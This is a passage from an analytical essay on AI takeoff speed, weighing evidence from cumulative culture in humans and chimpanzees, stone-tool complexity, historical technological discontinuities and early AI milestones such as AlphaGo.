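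Lewis and Laland explored this idea with a simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). Each simulated group starts with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, the group randomly invents another simple skill, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these four events and measured how many skills each group ended up with and how complex and useful they were.

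The probability of losing a skill explained 75 per cent of the variation in an overall score for cumulative culture, compared with 30 per cent for combining skills and 10 per cent for modifying them. Inventing simple skills from scratch had no significant effect. Culture didn't build up when more than half of all events were losses. It built up a little at exactly half and a great deal at 40 per cent.

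The threshold of one half follows from how the model works and isn't a finding about apes or people. Nearly every event either adds a skill or removes one, so a group that loses skills more often than it gains them can't accumulate many. At a loss rate of 40 per cent, a group makes a net gain of about one skill every five events, or roughly 1,000 over the whole run. Nobody in the model can invent a complicated skill in one go, which may partly explain why invention mattered so little.

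The simulation is more useful for showing that a modest improvement in copying could be enough to start cultural accumulation without any major change in the brain. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured how accurately any species typically copies, so we can't tell how far chimpanzees are from such a threshold.

Better copying also has little value for an animal whose neighbours know nothing worth copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brains and culture evolve together. Large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under many conditions when the simulated animals already learned a lot from one another, provided that copying was more than 85 per cent accurate. If they started out learning mostly by themselves, which is more realistic, copying had to be almost perfect for this to happen. The set-up puts social learning at a disadvantage,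 so these thresholds may be too high.

This gives Christiano some support, because it explains how natural selection could fail to favor culture for a very long time. But it also bears on Ngo's question of what would happen if someone selected for culture. A breeder could reward accurate copying from the start and still see very little useful culture until copying became good enough.

### Does a bigger group know more?

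A skill's survival also depends on how many people are trying to copy it. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net was worth more but harder to make. In each of 15 rounds, each player made one of the two, saw the other members' scores, and could look at the steps one of them had followed.

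*Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Yong, 2013) reports that the larger groups were more likely to be making nets at the end, and that they maintained the quality of their nets and improved their arrowheads. In the smaller groups, the nets became simpler and the arrowheads never improved. Most players who copied a tool made a worse one, but a larger group was more likely to include someone who matched or improved on the original. The advantage may level off, because *Bigger groups make better tools* (Science News Explores) reports that groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well.

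*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse, arguing that more of them gave up on nets than would be expected if their members were as able as people in small groups. In response, *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80 per cent chance of making the easier arrowhead in the last round, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of making a net. If group members act independently, the chance that at least one of them still makes nets is 36 per cent in a group of 2, 59 per cent in a group of 4, 83 per cent in a group of 8 and 97 per cent in a group of 16.

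A large group can therefore keep a difficult skill alive even if its members are no better at it than people in smaller groups. Individuals in the larger groups did seem more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Larger groups did worse in an experiment with paper planes. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make planes in chains of eight "generations". Before making a plane, each student looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. By the eighth generation, the average flight had become 1.21 metres longer among students who saw one plane, but had hardly changed among those who saw two or four.

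Derex's players could choose a successful design and ignore the others, but Fay's students had to look at all the planes they were given. Fay and colleagues suspect that this overloaded their memory, because students who saw more planes copied them less accurately. Other students, who worked alone and made eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres. So the experiment didn't show that copying beats practice, although the students who worked alone had much more practice than the others.

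Outside the laboratory, the best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the Tasmanians lost complex technology because too few people were left to learn from one another. Vaesen and co-authors (2016) replied that the models behind this argument work only under implausible conditions and conflict with the archaeological evidence. Fay and colleagues cite a review which found that Tasmanians lost some simple bone tools but made more complex things, including canoes.

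The way groups are connected may matter more than their size. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, combined human players with computer-controlled ones and found that groups could make more complex objects than anyone could make alone in the same time. Large populations did best when their groups were only partly connected, perhaps because each group could then develop different ideas before sharing them. Derex and Boyd suggest that modern human behaviour might have begun with a change in how groups interacted. If so, at least part of the human jump didn't require a new kind of brain. But they also found that individual reasoning ability was important for innovation.

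People don't always have to understand what they copy, though. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes experiments in which participants improved technology over several generations just by copying the more successful versions, without knowing why the changes worked.

### What chimpanzees learn from one another

Some researchers think apes don't copy techniques at all. They think an ape may notice where others are feeding or what they are using, but works out the method for itself. If so, ape culture could never go beyond what a single ape can invent.

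van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a box in each enclosure that worked like a vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. The chimpanzees had three months and plenty of balls, but none of them worked out how to do it.

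The researchers then trained one female in each group, which took eight daily sessions, and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to use the box. All 14 had first seen it done at least nine times, and those who had watched more successes tended to learn sooner.

The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn something from others that they are unlikely to discover alone. But their learning is unreliable. About 50 chimpanzees never learned, including one named Renate, who had been close by for 406 successful demonstrations. Van Leeuwen and colleagues couldn't be sure how much of the technique the successful chimpanzees had copied and how much they had worked out once they knew what to use.

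Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for signs of accumulation in the wild by combining genetic data with records of feeding techniques from 35 sites across Africa. Some of these techniques require several tools. In the Congo region, for example, chimpanzees dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fish for the termites with a plant stem whose end they have frayed into a brush. According to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, sets of tools like this showed the strongest links between populations that are now far apart but were once connected by migrating females.

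That is what we would expect if chimpanzees rarely invented such techniques and mostly learned them from newcomers. Where one site had a toolset and another had its simpler components, genetic links between the sites suggested that chimpanzees had developed the toolset from those components. The evidence is indirect, because wooden tools rot and nobody saw the techniques develop. The team's paper, *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), reports only "a few instances" of cumulative culture and attributes their rarity partly to limited contact between groups.

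If these findings hold up, chimpanzees have a weak form of the ability that made people powerful. Christiano can say that human culture had a precursor, as he would expect of a valuable technology, while Yudkowsky can say that the precursor existed for a very long time and had almost no effect on the world.

### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

Many archaeologists used to believe that modern behaviour began with a creative revolution 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments, bone tools and more varied stone tools seemed to appear together. One of them, Richard Klein, proposed that a genetic mutation had changed the human brain around that time, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. If he were right, the mutation would strongly support the human-chimpanzee argument, as a small biological change with an almost immediate effect.

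Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that archaeologists had relied too heavily on Europe, where the record changes abruptly because modern humans arrived from elsewhere and brought their technology. In Africa, the habits attributed to the revolution appear at different times and places, some of them more than 200,000 years before it supposedly happened. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans had built up modern behaviour gradually.

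Lewis and Laland give dates that fit this account. African sites from about 65,000 to 90,000 years ago contain abstract art, blades, barbed bone points and shell ornaments. But they describe a broader change between 35,000 and 45,000 years ago, when people made more elaborate tools and shelters, held ritual burials and carried materials over long distances. So progress may well have sped up at about the time Klein proposed, but much of what he wanted to explain had already begun.

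Genetic evidence also counts against the idea of a late mutation. The ancestors of some southern African peoples separated from those of most other people well over 100,000 years ago, yet all living populations have the same capacity for language and technology. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread between populations that were already largely separate. This was possible because they sometimes interbred, but the separation makes an older origin more likely.

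### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools provide a much longer record. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated the tools were to make by counting the different kinds of step in each of 62 toolmaking methods from 57 sites. Striking a stone fifty times in the same way counts as one kind of step. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* lists 33 possible kinds.

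They also needed to estimate how complicated a tool could become without cumulative culture, so they looked at tools used by other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random.

| Tools | Kinds of step |
|---|---|
| Made without cumulative culture (estimate) | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

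By this measure, our ancestors made nothing that required cumulative culture for the first million and a half years. For the next 1.2 million years, their best tools were at or just above the limit. Tools clearly too complicated for one untaught person to invent appeared only after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by then at the latest. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that this dependence may have begun before the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated.

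Toolmakers added three kinds of step to their most complicated tools during the 1.2 million years before the change and eleven during the 600,000 years after it, which is about seven times as fast. This comparison is crude because more recent sites are often easier to find and better preserved, and a larger sample of tools will tend to include a more complicated one. Even if the figure is right, the faster period lasted 24,000 generations of 25 years each, so the change looks more like an acceleration than a single jump.

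Other evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest signs of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then, some toolmakers were attaching stone points to wooden handles with adhesive, which is very hard to learn just by watching. But Lewis and Laland note that many archaeologists think *Homo erectus*, whose handaxes go back about 1.8 million years, already benefited greatly from cumulative culture. Since experts disagree by a million years about when cumulative culture started, it probably didn't start suddenly.

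For the long early period, *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost their knowledge. Perhaps each generation copied well enough to preserve a simple skill but not well enough to build on it, as the threshold model would predict. Or the earliest tools may have been so easy to make that people kept reinventing them, which would also leave no long gaps in the record.

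The record is hard to reconcile with one mutation that suddenly produced the modern mind. It fits better with the version of the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares gave in 2025, in which the brain improves gradually and the results come much faster later on. But the record doesn't establish that a threshold in the brain caused the acceleration, because stone tools can't be used to separate the possible causes. Brains were still growing 600,000 years ago, our ancestors were making more use of fire, and contact between groups may also have been changing.

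### Pope's one-time gain

Quintin Pope thinks culture explains the human jump, and that AI therefore won't repeat it. His 2023 essay starts from the difference in speed between evolution and learning. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. But for most of the history of life, nearly all of what an animal learned was lost when it died.

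Culture let people keep some of what they learned. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation treats an adjustment in the brain and a generation of natural selection as equally large steps, which is at best a rough guess. But even if his estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

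In Pope's account, brains had been improving steadily, but most of what they learned was wasted. When our ancestors found a way to avoid this waste, progress accelerated because a huge unused resource became available, so individual brains didn't need to suddenly become more powerful. In the terms of the takeoff debate, evolution had built up an overhang of learning.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable overhang. A developer who imitated evolution would train millions of small models, delete each one after training, and keep only slight changes to the design. Real developers put most of their computing power into training one large model. They also train it on human writing, so it starts with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of generations to collect.

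Developers usually train each new model from scratch, much as each generation had to learn most things anew before culture let people pass on what they knew. But even a perfect way of reusing the earlier training would be a small gain compared with what culture did for people, because, as Pope points out, each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the latest.

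Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI might speed up AI research or improve its own training data, and he considers the second closer to human culture. But he expects an AI that refines its own data to run into limits unless it also runs experiments and collects new information. He argues that forecasters should study these processes directly instead of expecting AI to follow the course of human evolution.

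### Did culture need a threshold too?

Several people who commented on Pope's essay objected that animals do pass on what they learn. Young lions, for instance, learn to hunt by watching older ones. One commenter argued that if evolution had needed only a way to transmit knowledge, every species that learns from its parents should have built a civilisation. The chimpanzee experiments support this objection, because apes can pass on knowledge and it has led to very little.

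Another commenter suggested that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than it received. This fits the simulations, in which a slight reduction in losses lets a group accumulate much more knowledge. If so, Pope's explanation has its own threshold, which raises the question of what took our ancestors past it.

Changes in individual brains probably explain part of the jump. Even apes that grow up among people don't learn to hold ordinary conversations, so our ancestors must have changed biologically in some way that made them better at copying, teaching or language. If that change was small, Yudkowsky's argument still works in a modified form, in which a slightly better brain made culture possible and culture produced the rest of the jump. Pope can reply that the cultural part took hundreds of thousands of years, and that AI already has the culture.

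It is less clear whether AI has everything it needs to add to that culture, because a language model doesn't normally store its new discoveries in its parameters. If it works out on Monday how a company's accounts fit together, it will have to reread its notes on Tuesday, unless its developers have trained it on Monday's work. In this respect, an AI's experience at work is like the learning of Pope's animals, most of which is lost when they die.

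One commenter illustrated the difference with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new information. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, improved in a similar way and far surpassed human players within days. The commenter thought language models could take off quickly if somebody found a stable way for them to learn like this. In a closely related point, Byrnes doubts whether language models can keep building on their own discoveries.

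Another commenter replied that this was just the usual argument for a sudden jump, with learning on the job as the missing insight. In the commenter's view, developers already had crude forms of this and hadn't worked harder on them because training on human text was cheaper. The commenter guessed that a method for learning without more human text would need less than 100 times as much computing power, and perhaps only about five times as much. If so, developers would adopt it when they ran short of text and improve it gradually, like their other methods.

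AI also differs from people in that developers can copy a trained model perfectly, so the errors that matter so much in Lewis and Laland's simulation don't occur when one copy replaces another. AI may therefore have already passed the threshold that held apes back. But perfect copying could also make learning on the job much more powerful once it works. A million copies that each work for one day collect more than 2,700 years of experience. If they could each night combine what they had learned, they would share knowledge far faster than any human society. They couldn't do this if each copy kept only its own notes, or if their lessons conflicted and couldn't be merged.

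### What would favour each side

Some of the evidence could come from prehistory. If tools became more complex whenever populations grew or came into closer contact, and not when brains changed, biology would add little to Pope's explanation. Evidence of a particular change in the brain just before the acceleration, with no change in population or contact, would favour a biological threshold. Ancient DNA may eventually help to date changes in the brain, although it rarely survives for 600,000 years.

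Experiments with animals would be more direct. Researchers could teach a difficult technique to several groups of chimpanzees, help some of them copy it more accurately, and see whether those groups also began to improve on it. If slightly better copying turned a skill that kept disappearing into one that kept improving, that would strongly support a threshold. If the benefits rose in proportion to the help, culture would look more like an ordinary technology.

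AI researchers could run a similar experiment much faster. They could give an AI a long project, replace it every few hours with a fresh copy that receives only what its predecessor wrote down, and count how many useful discoveries each copy adds and loses. They could then repeat the test with better models and better forms of memory. Gradual gains in the finished work would support Pope and Christiano. If the work instead kept stalling until the copies added slightly more than they lost, and then improved without obvious limit, AI would have a cultural threshold too, and researchers could anticipate it by tracking the ratio of discoveries added to discoveries lost.

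## How often technologies have jumped

Human evolution happened only once, so it can't show how unusual its pattern was. The history of technology offers many more cases, which can show how often inventions leap far ahead of past progress. The rarer such leaps have been, the stronger the specific reasons someone needs to predict one in AI.

### AI Impacts' search

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 trends from 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and bridges. Its researchers started with inventions that somebody thought might have caused a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they looked for a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend.

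Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives suspension bridges as an example of a jump. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old pace.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust, over 10 years | Robust, over 100 years |
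|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

"Robust" again means a clear break from trend. Ten events caused all 14 of the robust jumps worth more than a century, because one invention can affect several measures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

| Year | Event | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
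| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans |
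| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction |

Several of these jumps were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

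Some very important inventions caused no measurable jump. Penicillin made syphilis much less unpleasant to treat, but American deaths from the disease were already falling quickly. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* gives another example, the Haber process, which made artificial fertiliser possible. So even if AI turns out to be as important as its developers expect, its importance alone is little reason to predict a jump.

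### How the estimate changed

In its 2018 review, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". At that time, it had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The finished investigation found 15 events that caused clear jumps of at least that size, and 48 others that caused less certain ones. Grace concluded that jumps, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

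She gives two reasons for the change. The team had taken its difficulty finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but later came across many where it wasn't looking for them. It also began measuring every point in each trend, which revealed jumps that nobody would notice on a graph. She is less sure that these jumps matter.

On average, each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress. But such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, and 38 per cent in trends that had at least one. Hanson's argument about many small gains lacked this kind of figure. Small steps seem to account for most progress, but the largest steps account for a disproportionate share.

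Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this observation quickly and thinks somebody should check it. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress rather than a pause in which to catch up.

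The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound on how often ordinary technologies jump. The figures could also be too low, because some of the trends covered only a few years and may have jumped at other times.

### Sempere's survey

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also helped AI Impacts, tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including candles, condoms, radar and roller coasters, assuming that the site's editors hadn't chosen them with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that progress had jumped in 19, might have in 13 and probably hadn't in 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 per cent of the technologies.

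Sempere relied on his own judgement and took few measurements. He guessed that only a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or four of the 50 technologies (8 per cent). Somebody on the AI Impacts project replied that it had studied seven of the 12 and found large, robust jumps in three. At that rate, roughly five of the 12 would pass, or 10 per cent of the full list.

He also estimated that technologies with a big jump, leaving out printing, took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. That works out to a chance of about 1 per cent a year for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1 per cent a year for one picked at random. The second figure matches AI Impacts' average, but partly by luck, because some of its trends go back thousands of years to times when hardly anything changed.

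### Fission weapons

People who expect AI to jump usually argue from particular cases. In 2021 Yudkowsky's included fission weapons, the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin.

Fission weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had been doubling in power every 500 years, as those figures suggest, the bomb was equal to about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts, using a more detailed record, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. If we instead assume that explosives had been improving by a fixed amount each year, the jump was about three million years. Its size depends greatly on the curve we assume, but there is a jump under any reasonable curve.

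Grace reports that nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than ordinary explosives, although the estimates are very uncertain. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about 23 billion dollars in 2018 money, or more than 7 billion for each of the three bombs that the United States exploded in 1945. Later bombs were much cheaper because the factories already existed.

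The atomic bomb didn't cause a jump in how much destruction a single raid could do. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did in August. But the number of planes needed to destroy a city fell from hundreds to one, which changed what a war between two nuclear powers would mean.

The atomic bomb had precursors, but nobody could have used them as weapons. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and built the first self-sustaining reactor in 1942. Yudkowsky points out that a pile just short of a self-sustaining reaction existed an hour before the working one and was useless.

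Grace lists four features that may explain the jump to nuclear weapons. Fission released a kind of energy new to weapons. Governments suddenly spent far more on it than anyone had spent on explosives before. By the time people understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. Finally, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A secret sauce for intelligence would probably share at least the third feature. Shah doubts that AI has an equivalent of new physics, and he considers this the most important point in dispute.

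### The Wright Flyer

By the time the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, people had been going up in balloons for 120 years and flying gliders for more than a decade. The brothers themselves had built three gliders and a wind tunnel. They were the first to make a controlled, powered flight in a machine heavier than air. Yudkowsky is right that there was no earlier aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower.

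But the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, and ocean liners averaged that by 1909. The plane could fly only a few hundred feet, and Grace calculates that even if it could have crossed the Atlantic at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

Aeroplanes took another 16 years to cross the Atlantic without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped by about 350 years. But in the airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. Aeroplanes had been getting faster all along, but their speed made no difference to ocean travel until they could fly far enough to cross.

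Ballistic missiles repeated the pattern. A missile gets its speed at the start and then coasts, so even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The first missile that could cross the ocean was therefore bound to far exceed the speed record set by aircraft. Grace notes that someone tracking progress in rockets could have predicted the jump. A threshold in AI might be foreseeable in the same way, but engineers knew how wide the Atlantic was, and we don't know where a threshold in AI would be.

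Nate Soares suggested in the 2021 discussion that the two sides place AI at different points in this history. Christiano's side thinks AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright Flyer, and that the industry is now slowly improving that feeble machine into the equivalent of an airliner. Yudkowsky's side thinks the equivalent first flight for general intelligence is still to come.

### Bitcoin

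Yudkowsky asks which cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas, came out a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Nobody has named one. Cryptographers had already published most of Bitcoin's components, including digital signatures and a way to make computers prove they had done some work. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, was the first to combine them into a working currency without a central operator.

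But people could already send digital money. By 2006, e-gold, which backed its currency with gold, was handling roughly two billion dollars of payments a year, before the American authorities prosecuted it. Bitcoin handled almost nothing at first. It had no market price for months, and a coin reached one dollar only in February 2011, when all the coins in existence were worth about 5 million dollars. Ten years later the total was about a trillion dollars, nearly 200,000 times as much. It had doubled every seven months on average, with several crashes along the way.

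Bitcoin was a jump in technique, but its market value took many years to grow, though very quickly, from little to a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky thinks e-gold failed because regulators could shut it down, and that Bitcoin grew because they couldn't. He could argue that if regulators similarly hold back weaker AI systems, an AI that can get around them might have a much larger effect than its predecessors. But this would be a jump in effect, caused by the removal of an obstacle.

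### Measures that start from zero

AI Impacts leaves out of its count of jumps any case where a technology raised some measure from zero to a positive number, as the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin did. Someone who expects AGI to be the first of its kind could object that this excludes the jumps that matter.

AI Impacts calls this objection "starting high". The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build insect-sized ones first. If width can start high, perhaps economic or military power can too. AI Impacts answers that when a new ability is important, people have usually been pursuing the same goal by other means, so a broader measure of progress won't start from zero. For example, an AGI that transformed the economy would show up as a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for centuries.

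The answer works for the Flyer and Bitcoin, since travel and payments both had long histories. But a first appearance could still be a jump in the broader measure, and to check, somebody has to choose that measure and find data for it. AI Impacts concedes that it may have overlooked jumps in very broad measures.

### Why value may move more smoothly

Christiano's view concerns usefulness, so the most relevant trends are those that measure what people want. AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect fewer jumps in those trends. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and present guns fire them at 100 metres a second.

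Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $100 to a buyer and a fast one is worth $10,000. At first a fast gun would cost $50,000 to make, so nobody makes one. As methods improve, the cost falls, and manufacturers start selling fast guns as soon as they can make them for slightly less than $10,000. The speed of the best gun then jumps fivefold, but buyers gain hardly anything because the gun costs nearly as much as it is worth to them. Their benefit grows as the price falls.

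A big prize therefore attracts spending early, and the spending offsets most of the first gain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they jumped in power but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The wider data also point this way. Grace reports 4.6 jumps per trend in 16 measures of single product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but are not the product's main purpose. The other 22 measures had 0.7 jumps per trend. Only three of the 38 trends were meant to measure overall value. None of them jumped, but the sample is very small, and poor data make jumps in value hard to detect.

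The argument also depends on manufacturers knowing that the goal is valuable. If nobody realises that 500 metres a second is valuable, nobody will spend extra to reach it, and somebody may get there cheaply by accident. A secret sauce would be a surprise of that kind. The argument is strongest for goals that everyone can see, such as an AI that does office work reliably, and weakest for insights that nobody is looking for.

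Value for money measures the owner's gains after costs, not the effects on everyone else. Suppose a country spends 23 billion dollars on a weapon that is worth 24 billion to it. The country gains only 1 billion dollars on net, but its enemies are suddenly in much greater danger. One reader of Sempere's survey made a similar complaint about the whole subject, asking whether the growth of large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Smooth growth in value for money is therefore only partly reassuring to someone worried about losing control of AI.

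### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky mainly objects that this kind of evidence uses the wrong comparison. He thinks Christiano pictures AI as a competitive manufacturing industry, like chipmaking, in which many firms know which improvements will pay and add a few per cent every year. Such industries do progress smoothly, but Yudkowsky thinks major inventions often come from fields with too few people for anyone to have built a slightly worse version first. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on trains and ships, and that spending did not make the arrival of flight more gradual.

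Christiano largely agrees about small fields. He expects big improvements to be easier where nobody has spent much money, but he expects AI to be a field where people have spent a lot. In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at very roughly 10 billion dollars a year and predicted much more, and it has since grown enormously. That makes AI as a whole look less like aviation in 1903. But Yudkowsky's worry is that a jump could come from a neglected part of a well-funded field, and Byrnes's brain-like AI would be one such part.

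AI Impacts' list has evidence for both sides. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were odd projects, built for greater size or range than ordinary customers wanted, which fits Christiano's view that jumps happen where few people are competing. But shipping companies had been competing over transatlantic speed for about eighty years when an aeroplane made the crossing faster than their ships. Their competition kept ships improving smoothly but didn't prevent a jump from a different technology.

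Bensinger goes further and doubts that such lists are relevant at all. He imagines an alien who tells people in 1800 that new physics will one day let them build a bomb able to destroy a city. To judge whether the bomb might destroy the whole planet, he says, they should study physics, because they would learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings. Shah replies that history is still the right place to start when you know few details, and that the mention of new physics is a detail that should change the estimate. He would start with about a 5 per cent chance of a jump in AI and sees nothing yet that should move him far from it.

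Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, challenged Bensinger by pointing out that many start-ups also say some unexplored fact about the world will let them transform an industry. Anyone who ignores base rates for AI needs a practical way to avoid believing all of them.

### A base rate for AI

Eleven of AI Impacts' 14 robust century-sized jumps happened after 1800. If its trends cover an average of about a hundred years since then, the rate of such jumps for a single measure is about 0.3 per cent a year, or 3 per cent a decade. Including the clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years raises that to roughly 4 per cent a decade. Both figures come from trends that researchers chose because they seemed prone to jumps.

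The chance for AI as a whole is higher, because a jump in any of several abilities could matter. If there were five important measures, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of a jump in a decade, the chance of at least one jump in that decade would be 14 per cent. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be lower. The prediction in dispute is that AI will jump at about the point where it reaches human level, which is narrower than a jump at some time in its history. Shah notes that a 5 per cent chance of this narrower event is compatible with Sempere's 24 per cent for a technology's entire history. Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30 per cent, and the yearly chance at perhaps 2 per cent if there is to be one, but he said he had not reached those numbers in a principled way.

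A jump of a given number of years is much bigger when progress is fast. If a measure of AI doubles every year, a ten-year jump means improving it about a thousandfold at once. In a comment on Sempere's survey, one reader imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI, about 10,000 times as much as the leading projects of the time. At the rate training runs were then growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Yet a four-year lead could decide who controls the technology, so the historical rate is a poor guide to smaller jumps that would still be dangerous.

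A reasonable starting probability for a clear jump of decades' worth of progress near human level is about 5 per cent, and anything from 2 to 15 per cent would be hard to fault. At 5 per cent, nobody should expect such a jump merely because nuclear weapons made one, but nobody should dismiss the idea as unprecedented either. Evidence about AI itself could still change the estimate substantially. For example, evidence of a missing insight that was five times as likely if AI will jump as if it won't would raise the probability from 5 to 21 per cent.

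## Whether AI performance has jumped so far

If AI had already made several large jumps on the way to its present abilities, 5 per cent would be too low a starting estimate of the chance of a jump near human level. People who think AI has made such jumps usually mention AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and GPT-3. Researchers have had years to work out how much of each system's performance came from new ideas and how much from computing power and effort, though today's systems are far more capable.

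### AlphaGo

By 2011 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. That year Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years. Progress then slowed, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought superhuman play might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016.

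Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, points out that Yamashita's forecast was off by only a year. He thinks AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early compared with the slower trend just before it. Either way, the gap was smaller than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Coulom's guess would make the gap larger, but that was one expert's forecast, and others expected a shorter wait.

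Much of the departure came from hardware. Go programmers use Elo ratings, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. With the same method, the rating rose from about 2,200 on the weakest set-up to well over 3,000 on the strongest, the difference between an amateur and a professional.

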